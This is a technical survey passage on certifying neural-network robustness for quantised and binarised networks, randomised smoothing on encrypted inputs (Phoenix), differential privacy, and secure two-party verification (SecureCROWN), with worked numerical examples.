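For larger networks, a verifier can instead bound the difference between the original and the quantised version, as for polynomial activations. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) was the first to do this for networks with both quantised weights and quantised activations. Differential verification is harder here than for a polynomial network because the weights change as well as the activations, so each layer creates a new difference even before its activation function. Rounding then adds an error of up to half a unit per neuron.

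QEBVerif first propagates the difference between the two networks layer by layer. If the bound is too loose, it encodes both networks exactly as a mixed-integer linear program and solves it, which makes the method complete. On one ACAS Xu collision-avoidance network at a radius of 3 input steps, the first stage proved all 25 proposed error bounds for the 10-bit version, while subtracting separately computed output ranges proved none. At a radius of 26 steps, the first stage proved only 5. For the 4-bit version at radius 3, it proved none and subtraction proved 15, so propagating the difference can do worse when the rounding is coarse.

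The largest network in these experiments has four hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and almost 4 million weights, far more than the exact verifiers can handle. At 4 bits, however, the first stage proved only 1 of 150 proposed bounds. For classifiers, Zhang, Song and Sun bound only the error in the predicted class's logit, but transferring a robustness certificate also requires a bound for every other class's logit.

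Debbas and colleagues replace QEBVerif's first stage with zonotopes. They treat rounding and clipping as one function and enclose its staircase-shaped graph between two parallel lines, so each neuron adds one new symbol instead of two. For example, if a pre-activation z lies between −2 and 3 units, the clipped and rounded output lies between (2z − 1)/3 and (2z + 4)/3. A second version uses constrained zonotopes, which also include linear inequalities, such as one that keeps an output from being negative. This version gives tighter bounds but requires linear programming at the end.

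They tested both versions on ten ACAS Xu networks with 6, 8 and 10 bits, around a single input point. The table gives the average width of the interval each method proves for the quantisation error.

| Radius | Plain zonotope | Constrained zonotope | QEBVerif, first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/256 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6/256 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13/256 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 26/256 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

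The plain zonotope took 2 milliseconds on average, and the other two methods about half a second. At small radii the constrained zonotope is clearly the best of the three. At large radii all three bounds are very wide, and the zonotope bounds barely reflect quantisation error. At a radius of 19/256, they changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, although four extra bits should make the rounding errors about sixteen times smaller. Most of their width must therefore come from the looseness of the analysis. Debbas and colleagues propagate the original and the quantised network separately and subtract at the end, so the approximation errors from the two analyses do not cancel.

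### Training networks that stay robust as integers

Designers can also train the network with its rounding in place, which is called quantisation-aware training. Rounding has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent could not train the network through it. Designers therefore usually round when computing the output but ignore the rounding when computing gradients.

For networks trained in this way, Zhang and colleagues found that those with more bits were more robust, even where accuracy hardly changed. The average maximum radius was 9 pixel steps for a 6-bit digit classifier and 5 for its 4-bit counterpart. These averages exclude the images on which the search timed out, which differed between the two networks. The finding is compatible with that of Giacobbe and colleagues, who rounded one trained network to different precisions, whereas Zhang and colleagues trained a new network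 for each precision.

Networks can be trained to be easier to certify. Quantisation-aware interval bound propagation, which Mathias Lechner and colleagues published in 2023, propagates an interval through the rounded network at each training step and uses a loss that favours a positive worst-case margin. Interval bounds, which take little compute, are then more likely to certify the finished network. This suits private inference well because a designer who has to retrain the network for low precision anyway can add the robustness objective at the same time.

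### Binarised networks

The extreme case is a binarised network, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. A neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds the products, and outputs the sign of the sum. The product of two such numbers is +1 if they match and −1 otherwise, so a single logic gate can compute it. That gate adds almost no overhead to a garbled circuit, and XONN, a private inference system from 2019, relies on this. TFHE can compute the sign with a lookup table.

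Binarised networks also suit exact verification. The network is a logical circuit, so a verifier can translate it into a Boolean formula and give it to a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy it. Narodytska and colleagues introduced this approach, and QVIP generalises their encoding to more bits. Other methods compile the network into a decision diagram, a compact graph of all its decisions. They can then count the adversarial inputs in a ball instead of only deciding whether one exists. *Scalable Digital Compute-in-Memory Ising Machines for Robustness Verification of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) uses Ising machines, special hardware that searches for good settings of many two-valued variables.

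If the private protocol evaluates the circuit exactly, a certificate for a binarised network also applies to the private version, without any allowance for error. However, binarised networks are less accurate, since one bit per weight is too little for many tasks. Henzinger and colleagues say such networks are not very common in practice.

### Matching the protocol's own arithmetic

The bit-vector encodings, QVIP, QEBVerif and the zonotope method all model a chip that rounds in a fixed way and never overflows when computing intermediate sums. None of them models the arithmetic of a particular encryption or secret-sharing library. If a protocol truncates exactly and never overflows, its arithmetic may differ from the modeled arithmetic only in the rounding rule, but the difference is larger for other protocols.

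Overflow is one reason. A quantised network on a chip clips values that are too large, which limits the error, but in a secret-sharing protocol such values wrap around and change sign. With the modulus of 1,000 from the running example, 520 becomes −480. Most analyses assume that this never happens, including the one for Song and colleagues' private verifier, described in a later section. A designer can prove the assumption by computing an interval for every intermediate sum and checking that the interval fits in the ring.

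Random truncation is the other reason. An exact verifier could handle the one-unit error by adding a separate 0-or-1 variable to each truncated result. A certificate would then cover every outcome of the random rounding except the rare large errors, whose total probability the designer can bound separately. At very low precision, this approach could be too pessimistic to be useful. In the running example with a step of 0.25, the smallest margin is a single step, and an error of one unit in each logit could reverse the decision.

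Secret-sharing protocols, however, usually have more bits than they need, and a simple error bound is then enough. Suppose the running example uses 12 fractional bits and truncates each logit once. Rounding the input changes the margin by at most 2^(−12), and so does each of the two truncations. The total change is at most about 0.0007, so the ordinary linear bound of 0.10 also certifies the private network, apart from the tiny chance of a large truncation error.

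## Certificates from random noise, on encrypted data and under differential privacy

The verifiers described so far must model the private network's polynomials, noise or rounding. Randomised smoothing avoids this by treating the network as a black box. It classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and takes a majority vote. If one class wins clearly enough, that class provably wins the vote for every input within a certain distance of the original, whatever the network's activations, precision or depth.

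### Why a clear majority proves a radius

Let F(x) be the class the network predicts for x. The smoothed classifier G returns the class that F is most likely to predict after independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to every coordinate of x. Let p be the probability that F predicts this class under the noise.

Suppose an attacker moves x by a distance r, measured as l2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the class cannot lose all its votes at once. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives a lower bound that holds for every architecture and every x:

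new probability of the class ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The class keeps its majority as long as the right-hand side exceeds one half, which is the case for every r below

radius = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1.28, so the radius is 0.64. The class still has a probability of at least 75% at a distance of 0.3, but this may fall to 50% at 0.64.

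This one-sided formula uses only the winner's probability and assumes the runner-up could get all the other votes. *Position* (2025) gives a two-sided version, σ/2·(Φ⁻¹(p1) − Φ⁻¹(p2)), where p2 is the runner-up's probability. If p2 is 0.05 in the example, the radius rises to 0.73.

The bound is exact when the decision boundary is flat, as it is near x0 in the running example. The rival class can win only if x2 is negative, and x0 is 0.4 away from that region. With σ = 0.1, the noise has to lower x2 by four standard deviations, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. If ties count for the correct class, the radius is about 0.1·4 = 0.4, the full distance to the boundary.

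### Proving the majority with a statistical test

For a real network, p is usually impossible to compute exactly, so the certificate relies on a sample. The procedure that Jovanović and colleagues adapt for encrypted data first fixes a target radius R, which means the class needs a probability above τ = Φ(R/σ). It guesses the winning class from a small batch of noisy copies, then counts the votes for that class in a fresh batch of n copies. A one-sided binomial test computes how likely at least that many votes would be if the true probability were only τ. If the result is at most α, the procedure certifies the class, and otherwise it abstains. Reusing the first batch would inflate the count, because the class was chosen for doing well there.

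The number of copies limits the radius. Even if all n copies agree, the test can only establish a probability of α^(1/n). For n = 128 and α = 0.001, that is 0.947, so with σ = 0.5 the test cannot prove a radius above 0.81. In the running example, proving a radius close to 0.4 with σ = 0.1 would take about 220,000 copies, all in agreement. More noise allows a larger radius with fewer copies, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, notes that too much noise destroys the information that separates the classes.

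*Robust Privacy* (2026) divides certification methods into deterministic ones, such as bound propagation, and probabilistic ones based on smoothing. A sound deterministic verifier's certificates are always correct, whereas a smoothing certificate can be wrong with probability up to α. As with encryption noise, an attacker can make a failure more likely by repeating the query.

A smoothing certificate also applies to G, not F, so the service has to run the whole vote for every query. The certificate covers an l2 ball, whereas most verifiers in earlier sections work with boxes. A box fits inside a ball of radius R if the box's radius is at most R/√d, where d is the number of input values. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so a ball of radius 0.64 contains a box of radius just under 3/255.

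### Smoothing an encrypted image

*Private and Reliable Neural Network Inference* (Jovanović, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) presents Phoenix, the first system to run this procedure under homomorphic encryption. The client encrypts one image with CKKS and sends it to the server, which does the rest. The server copies the encrypted image by rotating and adding ciphertexts, then draws the noise itself and adds it to the encrypted pixels without access to the unencrypted image.

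The client could add the noise before encrypting, but then the service provider could not vouch for the result. The guarantee depends on σ, the number of copies and the test, and a client could get any of these wrong, deliberately or by accident. The client would also have to send more data.

Each ciphertext holds 65,536 numbers, enough for 32 copies of a handwritten digit, so the 32 copies for the guess and the 128 for the vote fit into five ciphertexts. The network uses trained quadratic activations instead of ReLUs.

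### Voting and testing without branching

An ordinary program finds the largest logit by comparing values and branching on the results. A server cannot branch on encrypted values, so Phoenix replaces each step with arithmetic. It mainly uses a polynomial approximation of the sign function, which is 1 for positive numbers and −1 for negative ones.

Jovanović and colleagues illustrate this with the logits 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. For each logit, the server subtracts each of the other three, takes the signs of the differences and adds them up. This gives the scores 1, 3, −1 and −3. With four classes, the winner always scores 3 and the runner-up 1. Subtracting 2 and dividing by 6 gives −1/6, 1/6, −1/2 and −5/6, so only the winner is positive. A second sign polynomial turns these into −1, 1, −1 and −1. Halving them and adding one half gives 0, 1, 0 and 0, which is one vote for the second class.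 Rotations and additions then sum the votes of all the copies.

The binomial test normally requires a calculation that is hard to express in sums and products. But for fixed n, τ and α, a higher count always makes the test easier to pass, so the server can work out the lowest passing count in advance. With the settings for the digit network (n = 128, τ = 0.76, α = 0.001), that count is 112. The server subtracts 111 from every count and multiplies the result by a vector with a 1 for the guessed class and 0 for every other class.

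Suppose 120 copies vote for the digit 7. After decryption, the client finds a 9 in the position for 7 and zeros elsewhere. The prediction is certified if the number is positive; otherwise, Phoenix abstains.

The server guesses the winning class by averaging the logits of the first batch instead of counting votes, which saves one of the computationally heavy searches for the largest value. A wrong guess normally leads to an abstention, because the wrong class would not get enough votes, and it does not increase the chance of a false certificate. According to Jovanović and colleagues' formula, the digit network still needs 53 successive multiplications, 45 of them to find the largest logit.

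The client learns the guessed class and how far its count is from the threshold. It learns the class even when Phoenix abstains, unless the count is exactly 111. Another sign polynomial could hide the count, and the class after an abstention, but would use more levels. The client does not see the logits, which makes the model harder to copy. The server does not learn the image, the prediction or whether the certificate succeeded. The server can send the radius and the error probability unencrypted because they do not depend on the image.

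### How approximation failures enter the error probability

The sign polynomial is accurate only for inputs between −1 and 1 that are not too close to zero. Jovanović and colleagues therefore require the logits to stay within a fixed range and any two logits to differ by a minimum amount. For the digit network, the range is −80 to 60 and the minimum difference is 0.0056. If both conditions hold, the approximation introduces no error into the vote.

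They measured how often test images violate each condition and calculated an upper confidence limit for each rate. Both limits hold together with 90% confidence. Adding them to α gives the total error probability, which is 0.28% for the digit network and 1.2% for the CIFAR-10 network, where α accounts for only 0.1 percentage points. To allow for a few near-ties, they let up to 1% of an image's copies violate the second condition and raised τ from 0.75 to 0.76 to compensate. The calculation leaves out CKKS's own noise, which they consider negligible.

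These error probabilities are averages over images like those in the test set. But in Phoenix's threat model, an attacker may tamper with an image before the client encrypts it, and could look for one that violates the conditions. Jovanović and colleagues ran attacks on 200 training images when choosing the range, which makes such images harder to find but does not bound the error probability on them.

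Proven ranges like those in Kern and colleagues' construction could close part of this gap. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so the proof would have to allow a small probability that a noisy copy falls outside the range.

### Accuracy, agreement and cost

Jovanović and colleagues tested Phoenix on digits (MNIST), colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and census records (Adult). For the census records, the network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. On this task, they certified individual fairness, which requires the same prediction for similar people. This is robustness with a separate distance scale for each attribute.

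| Network | Accuracy | l2 radius | Predictions certified | Error probability | Time per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 96.8% | 0.34 | 86.1% | 0.28% | 15 minutes |
| Photographs | 52.7% | 0.17 | 47.7% | 1.20% | 110 minutes |
| Census records | 81.6% | not applicable | 95.7% | 0.14% | 7 minutes |

Jovanović and colleagues define certified accuracy, the fourth column, as the share of inputs on which Phoenix does not abstain. This share includes wrong predictions, so it can exceed the accuracy on census records. The share of predictions that are both correct and certified may be lower.

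The radius of 0.17 for photographs is too small to cover the box of radius 1/255 that many verifiers use, which requires a radius of 0.22. The radius of 0.34 for digits covers a box of radius about 3/255.

At the same radius, raising the noise level σ from 0.5 to 1.5 for the digits lowered the required majority from about 75% to 59%, but it also lowered the share of certified predictions from 86.1% to 44.0%.

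On about 100 inputs per network, chosen to include abstentions and wrong predictions, Phoenix always gave the same final result on encrypted data as the unencrypted procedure did. Encryption is too slow for larger tests, so Jovanović and colleagues also simulated Phoenix on the full test sets, without encryption but with all its other approximations. At least 99.97% of the simulation's final results matched those of the unencrypted procedure. The guessed class differed for about 5% of the photographs, but this rarely changed the final result because most of these images led to an abstention anyway.

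In a timing run on a 64-core machine, processing one digit took 856 seconds. Running the network took 662 seconds, finding the largest logits took 157, and copying and adding noise took 37. Counting and testing took less than a second. This works out to about 5 seconds per noisy copy, because packing lets the server process 32 copies at once. Adding one layer to the network more than doubled the total to 1,935 seconds. Each new client also needs a one-time setup of up to 15 minutes.

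The protocol sends one ciphertext in each direction, plus at most two unencrypted values. The encryption parameters imply an upload of roughly 90 megabytes for a digit and a much smaller reply.

Phoenix seems to have no direct successor from 2025 or 2026, although encrypted inference has advanced a great deal. *SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026), a survey of private inference for language models, counts 20 CKKS-based frameworks that run such models. Phoenix's networks are small, and the one for digits has a single hidden layer of 32 neurons. Their size therefore probably reflects the software of 2022 more than the limits of encrypted smoothing.

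### From a privacy bound to a robustness certificate

Differential privacy uses noise to hide how much any single record contributes to a result. A randomised algorithm A is (ε_DP, δ)-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring databases d and d′ and any set S of possible outputs,

P( A(d) in S ) ≤ e^ε_DP · P( A(d′) in S ) + δ.

Neighbouring databases usually differ in one person's record. When ε_DP and δ are small, the output has almost the same distribution whether or not that person's data is included, so it reveals little about them.

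Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, apply the same definition to a single image. In their method, PixelDP, the pixels are the records, and two images are neighbours if they differ by no more than the attack the designer wants to withstand. The network adds noise to its input or to an early layer and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each class. The classifier picks the class with the highest expected score.

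The certificate takes two steps. The first is to turn the bound on probabilities into a bound on expected scores. The expected value of a score between 0 and 1 is the integral, over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the score exceeds t. Applying the privacy bound at every threshold gives, for neighbouring images x and x′,

E[A_k(x)] ≤ e^ε_DP · E[A_k(x′)] + δ.

The second step applies this bound in both directions. For the winning class k, rearranging it gives the lowest expected score that an attack can cause:

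E[A_k(x′)] ≥ ( E[A_k(x)] − δ ) / e^ε_DP.

For a rival class i, swapping x and x′ gives the highest:

E[A_i(x′)] ≤ e^ε_DP · E[A_i(x)] + δ.

The decision is safe if the first limit exceeds the second for every rival. Multiplying both sides by e^ε_DP gives the PixelDP condition:

E[A_k(x)] > e^(2·ε_DP) · E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε_DP)·δ.

For example, if ε_DP = 0.3, δ = 0 and the expected scores are 0.65 and 0.35, the right-hand side is e^0.6 × 0.35 ≈ 0.638. The winning class's score of 0.65 is just above this, so the prediction is certified. In the worst case, that score drops to 0.482 and its rival's rises to 0.472.

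With only two classes, the condition is slightly too strict because the two scores add up to 1. If the rival's score is at most 0.472, the winner's score is at least 0.528.

Larger attacks require more noise. For attacks of size L in l1 distance (the sum of the absolute changes), adding Laplace noise with a standard deviation of √2·L/ε_DP to the pixels gives δ = 0. With ε_DP = 0.3 and L = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.47, almost half the pixel range. Gaussian noise works for l2 distance but requires a positive δ. Lecuyer and colleagues stress that δ does not make the certificate probabilistic, because the condition already allows for its worst effect on the expected scores. The only uncertainty comes from estimating these scores with a finite number of noisy runs.

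PixelDP was the first certified defence to work on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. With noise designed for attacks of length 0.1, accuracy fell from 77.5% to 68.3%, and 59% of predictions were both correct and certified for l2 changes of up to 0.09. Certifying a prediction typically took about 300 noisy runs.

The direct analysis of Gaussian noise gives much larger radii than the PixelDP formulas. With σ = 0.5 and expected scores of 0.9 and 0.1, the PixelDP formulas certify a radius of about 0.195 at the best choice of ε_DP and δ, compared with 0.64 from the direct analysis. The PixelDP radius is smaller because a single pair of ε_DP and δ describes the noise only coarsely. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead uses the privacy profile, which lists the smallest valid δ for every ε_DP. The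 profile is equivalent to the direct analysis and makes it easier to combine several sources of noise in one certificate.

### Why private training gives no such certificate

Most differentially private machine learning adds noise during training, not when the network classifies an input. The standard method is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). In each training step, it computes a gradient for every example in the batch, shortens any gradient longer than a fixed limit, and adds Gaussian noise to the update. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) lists Google and Meta among the users of DP-SGD and mentions VaultGemma, a language model that Google trained with differential privacy.

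DP-SGD's guarantee applies to any two training sets that differ in one person's data, and it limits how much the trained weights reveal about that person. It does not restrict how the trained network's output changes between an image and a slightly altered copy. Lecuyer and colleagues make the same distinction, noting that private training does not necessarily produce a network that satisfies the PixelDP condition and that training a PixelDP network does not protect the training data.

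Private training can also support certificates against backdoor attacks, in which the attacker alters both the training data and the input to be classified. If changing one training record barely affects the distribution of trained models, then changing a few records has a limited effect too. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks* combines this guarantee with Gaussian noise on the input to protect against changes there, and tests the resulting certificates on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

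### How robust privately trained models are

Several studies suggest that private training makes networks easier to fool. In the latest, *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, Xu and Chen (2026) analyse DP-SGD in a small convolutional network and derive an upper bound on the loss under attack that includes a term proportional to the training noise. They give two reasons for the effect: the network learns random patterns from the noise that are unrelated to the classes, and the noise makes the weights grow, so the same change to the input moves the pre-activations further. However, a rising upper bound does not prove that the loss itself rises, and in their experiments on synthetic data it rose only for some classes and groups.

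They also trained networks on real images with ε_DP = 3 and attacked them at a radius of 4/255. Accuracy fell from 97% to 95% on MNIST and from 58% to 3% on CIFAR-10. They reported no network trained without privacy for comparison, so the CIFAR-10 drop may not be due to privacy. Sarkar and colleagues' conventionally trained CIFAR-10 networks classified fewer than 1% of images correctly under attack.

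In another experiment, Xu and Chen showed that a network can lose robustness while its clean accuracy stays high. They made the digits smaller by adding padding around them and shrinking the images back to their original size. With a padding ratio of 50%, the privately trained network correctly classified 95% of clean images and 50% of attacked ones. At a ratio of 75%, those figures fell to 86% and 1%.

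*Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) concludes from earlier studies that models trained with DP-SGD tend to be less robust than the same models trained without it. The suggested reason is that clipping gradients and adding noise slow training and make decision boundaries less smooth.

Training for robustness can also weaken privacy. Adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, can make a model depend more on individual examples. This makes it easier for an attacker to tell whether a particular record was in the training set. In one study of six defences against adversarial inputs, all six made these membership inference attacks more successful.

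A designer can still try to get both guarantees by training privately and adding noise again at inference. *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) was an early attempt, with a PixelDP-style check for each prediction. However, standard smoothing may not be enough. Xu and Chen cite Wu and colleagues (2024), who found that DP-SGD makes the loss surface less smooth and that restoring certified robustness takes a specialised form of randomised smoothing.

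## Verifying robustness while the model and the input stay secret

Phoenix hides both the client's image and the company's weights, but its certificate covers a vote over noisy copies of the image and has a small chance of being wrong. A deterministic certificate for the network itself is harder to produce privately, because bound propagation combines the weights of all the layers and evaluates the result around the input. Song and colleagues developed SecureCROWN, a protocol that lets a company and a hospital run linear bound propagation together without revealing the weights or the scan to each other.

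### Who holds what

The company splits its weights and biases into shares and sends one share of each number to the hospital. The hospital does the same with the scan, the radius and a vector that selects the margin. This vector has a 1 for the correct class, a −1 for one other class and zeros elsewhere. Splitting it into shares keeps the company from learning which classes the hospital is comparing. Both parties know the number of layers and their widths.

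The parties then compute on shares until each holds one share of the lower bound on the margin. The company sends its share to the hospital, which adds the two shares to get the bound, while the company learns nothing, not even the outcome.

SecureCROWN also needs a trusted dealer, who gives both parties random numbers before the computation starts. The dealer never sees the weights or the scan but must not collude with either party, because a colluding party could use the random numbers to unmask the other's secrets. Trusted hardware could replace the dealer, or the two parties could generate the random numbers themselves with a slower protocol.

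Song and colleagues prove security against semi-honest parties. The proof shows that each party could simulate every message it receives using only its own input and output, so the messages reveal nothing beyond these.

### Multiplying and comparing hidden numbers

For each multiplication of shared numbers, the dealer supplies shares of a Beaver triple, which consists of the random numbers a, b and a·b described in the first section.

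In the running example, the parties have to multiply the radius, 0.2, by the sum of the first neuron's absolute weights, |1| + |1| = 2, to find how far its pre-activation can move. The radius is the hospital's secret and the weights are the company's. Working modulo 1,000 as before, the parties hold shares of 20 (the radius in hundredths) and of 2. Suppose the triple is a = 417, b = 86 and a·b = 862, which is 35,862 modulo 1,000. The parties reveal only 20 − 417 and 2 − 86, which are 603 and 916 modulo 1,000. The product is then

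862 + 916·417 + 603·86 + 603·916 = 40 (modulo 1,000),

which stands for 0.40. This matches the range [0.2, 1.0] found earlier, which is 0.6 plus or minus 0.4. Neither party sees the 40, because each computes only its own share of the sum. The parties must never reuse a triple, since the revealed differences would then show how two secrets differ.

Comparisons use function secret sharing, which splits a function, rather than a number, between two parties. Suppose the parties need to know whether the second neuron's lower limit, −0.60, is negative. They hold shares of 940, which represents −0.60 modulo 1,000, with 500 to 999 standing for negative numbers. They add a random mask that neither of them knows, say 275, and reveal the sum, 215. The mask also shifts the negative range to 775 through 999 and 0 through 274, which includes 215. But a party that knew the shifted range could work out the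 mask and the secret.

The dealer could hide the range by writing a table of 1,000 rows that has a 1 in each row standing for a negative number and a 0 in every other row. The dealer splits every entry into two random shares and gives each party one column of shares. If both parties look up row 215, they might find 638 and 363, which add up to 1 modulo 1,000. Each column on its own is random, so neither party can tell from its column where the ones are.

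SecureCROWN uses 64-bit numbers, so such a table would have 2^64 rows. Function secret sharing compresses each column into a key of about one kilobyte, from which a party can compute any entry. If μ is the resulting 0-or-1 value, still in shares, then ReLU(x) = (1 − μ)·x and |x| = (1 − 2μ)·x, each of which takes one more multiplication. An exact truncation protocol uses the same kind of comparison and always rounds down, which avoids the random truncation errors of simpler secret-sharing protocols.

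### Linear bounds without branches

An ordinary verifier checks the signs of a neuron's limits, l and u, and then uses one of three formulas for its lines. The parties can't branch in this way, because the choice would reveal whether the neuron is always on, always off or unstable. Song and colleagues replace the three cases with one formula for the slope:

α = ReLU(u) / ( ReLU(u) + ReLU(−l) + ε_s ).

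If the neuron is always off, the numerator and the slope are both zero. If it is always on, ReLU(−l) is zero and the slope is almost 1. If it is unstable, the formula gives almost exactly the chord's slope, u/(u − l). The small public constant ε_s, normally 0.0001, prevents division by zero when both limits are close to zero.

The lower line is α·z and the upper line is α·z plus an intercept. The intercept matters only where the verifier uses the upper line, which depends on the sign of the neuron's coefficient in the expression being bounded. Let A be that coefficient after multiplication by the slope. The neuron then contributes

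−ReLU(−A)·ReLU(−l)

to the constant term of the lower bound. In the running example, the second neuron enters the margin with a minus sign, so A is about −0.25, and with l = −0.6 the contribution is −0.25·0.6 = −0.15. This is the constant in the linear bound from the first section, 0.75·x1 + 1.25·x2 − 0.15. For the first neuron, A is positive and the contribution is zero. The upper bound uses ReLU(A) in place of −ReLU(−A).

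These formulas remove branches but not comparisons, because every ReLU contains a sign test. They let the parties process whole layers at once, since all neurons go through the same steps. The number of tests is still large. In a layer with 256 neurons, the matrix of coefficients has up to 65,536 entries, and each needs fresh keys every time the parties propagate bounds back through that layer.

Using the same slope for both lines also saves work, because the upper and lower bounds share one matrix of coefficients. But Zhang and colleagues improved on this older choice by picking the lower slope separately for each neuron, so SecureCROWN's bounds can be looser than those of current verifiers, even if the private arithmetic is exact.

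### Dividing without a division operation

The slope formula needs a reciprocal, which shares of integers do not directly provide. The parties first get a rough value from a lookup table and then refine it by the Newton–Raphson method. To find 1/x from an estimate w, they replace w with

w·(2 − x·w),

which uses only multiplication and subtraction. For x = 0.8, the answer is 1.25. Starting from 1.2, one step gives 1.248 and a second gives 1.249997. The relative error falls from 4% to 0.16% to 0.0003%, because each step squares it.

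SecureCROWN stores numbers with 26 fractional bits. The lookup gives a reciprocal accurate to about 13 bits, and one refinement step doubles that to about 26. Ordinary private inference can often tolerate a rougher reciprocal, but in verification an error in one slope passes through every earlier layer's weights and could change the sign of a bound near zero.

### Agreement with the ordinary calculation

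Song and colleagues compared SecureCROWN with an unencrypted version of the same algorithm on five digit classifiers and three classifiers of small colour photographs. On up to 100 images per setting, the two versions' decisions always matched. The researchers chose many of the radii to be close to the largest that linear bounds can certify, so that some images would pass and others would fail.

The bounds themselves differed slightly. On certified images, the average relative error rose from less than 0.0001% for the smallest network to 0.17% for the deepest. For one digit classifier at a radius of 0.1, where no image was certified, the error was about 9%, but those bounds were presumably far below zero.

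The certified radii are small. On the deepest photo-classification network, SecureCROWN certified 28 of 52 images against one competing class at a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one step in pixel intensity. On a shallower one, it certified none of 45 images at a radius of two steps. The unencrypted calculation produced the same results, so tighter bounds or networks trained for robustness would help more here than better cryptography.

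### Time, traffic and preparation

One query took between 0.1 and 200.5 seconds, depending on the model and the simulated network connection. The largest model, with nine hidden layers of 200 neurons and about 0.94 million weights, took at least 151 seconds even on a fast local connection. Bounding each layer requires a separate pass back to the input, so the number of message rounds grows with the square of the depth. Delay therefore matters more than bandwidth. Raising the round-trip time from 40 to 60 milliseconds added about 5% to the query time, while cutting the bandwidth from 600 to 370 megabits per second changed it by less than 2%.

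| Network | Online traffic | Preparation time | Preparation data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, one hidden layer of 20 | 0.77 MB | 0.17 s | 39 MB |
| Digits, two hidden layers of 256 | 32 MB | 4.2 s | 1.6 GB |
| Digits, four hidden layers of 256 | 113 MB | 13.9 s | 5.7 GB |
| Digits, six hidden layers of 256 | 239 MB | 29.2 s | 11.9 GB |
| Photographs, nine hidden layers of 200 | 604 MB | 71.2 s | 31 GB |

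The preparation data consists of the dealer's triples and keys. Song and colleagues call this preparation one-time because the dealer can do it before anyone has chosen an input, but every query uses up a fresh portion of the data.

Each query also covers only one rival class, so a complete certificate for a ten-class classifier takes nine queries. For the largest network, these require about 280 GB of preparation data and 23 to 30 minutes of computation. Only the last backward pass depends on the rival class, so a protocol that handled all nine together should need much less of both.

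Song and colleagues also ran their algorithm in MP-SPDZ, a general-purpose framework for secure computation. Their specialised protocol, SecureCROWN, was much faster. On the digit classifier with four hidden layers, it took 4.3 seconds and 113 MB of communication, compared with 183 seconds and 1.26 TB for the semi-honest MP-SPDZ version. The difference in communication may be partly due to accounting, because the 113 MB excludes the dealer's 5.7 GB.

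A version of the MP-SPDZ program that withstands malicious parties took 586 seconds and 10.88 TB. Such protocols attach a secret tag to each shared number. The tag depends on a key that neither party knows in full, so a party that alters its share during the computation cannot produce a matching tag and is very likely to be caught. A specialised malicious-secure version of SecureCROWN could take far less time and data, but nobody has built one yet.

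### Can a private certificate be wrong?

Agreement with an ordinary verifier on test images does not prove soundness. The constant ε_s makes every non-zero slope slightly too small, which is harmless for the lower line but can push the upper line below the ReLU.

In the running example, the second neuron has the limits −0.6 and 0.2, so its slope is 0.2/0.8001 instead of 0.25. At z = 0.2, the upper line reaches 0.199975 while the ReLU outputs 0.2, so the line is not a valid upper bound. The first neuron's slope is also slightly too small, but that error lowers the margin bound. At the worst corner, (0, 0.2), it lowers the bound by 0.00002, while the second neuron's error raises it by 0.0000125. The bound moves only from 0.10000 to 0.09999 and is still correct.

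This compensation is luck, and it fails if the correct class's logit is a constant 0.19999 and the rival's remains ReLU(x1 − x2). At the corner (0.4, 0.2), the rival's logit is 0.2, so the network is not robust. SecureCROWN's formula still gives a positive lower bound, 0.19999 − 0.199975 = 0.000015, so the hospital would receive a false certificate.

Song and colleagues acknowledge that ε_s could change a decision when the bound is very close to zero. They show that each neuron's lines shift by at most ε_s, but later weights can magnify the shift. In their experiments, no decision changed even when they raised ε_s a thousandfold to 0.1, although the bounds of certified images then moved by 6% on average. They leave provable soundness to future work.

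In exact arithmetic, the parties could remove this particular error by using ReLU(−l) + ε_s instead of ReLU(−l) when they compute the intercept. An unstable neuron's upper line then becomes α·(z − l + ε_s), which equals u at z = u and is slightly above zero at z = l. A straight line that is at or above the ReLU at both ends of an interval is also at or above it in between, so the bound is valid. The same argument works for neurons that are always on. The correction requires no communication because it only adds a public constant to a share. In the running example, the corrected bound is 0.09997.

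The verification would still have to allow for rounding error. Truncation always rounds down, and Newton–Raphson approaches the reciprocal from below. Song and colleagues bound the total rounding error and find that it can grow exponentially with depth if the layers have large weights, though it did not grow this way in their tests. The hospital could require the bound to exceed a safety threshold instead of zero, but the right threshold depends on the company's secret weights.

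The analysis also assumes that no number overflows. Multiplying two numbers with 26 fractional bits temporarily produces 52 fractional bits, so a 64-bit number can only hold values up to about 2,000 in magnitude. A bound below about -2,000 could wrap around and appear positive.

### What the hospital can learn

SecureCROWN reveals the exact lower bound, not just whether it is positive. If the hospital sets the radius to zero, this bound is essentially the margin. In the running example, a query at (0.2, 0.4) returns about 0.60 and one at (0.3, 0.4) returns about 0.70, so the margin rises by 1 for each unit of x1, which is the first neuron's weight. With enough such queries, a hospital could reconstruct much of a small network.

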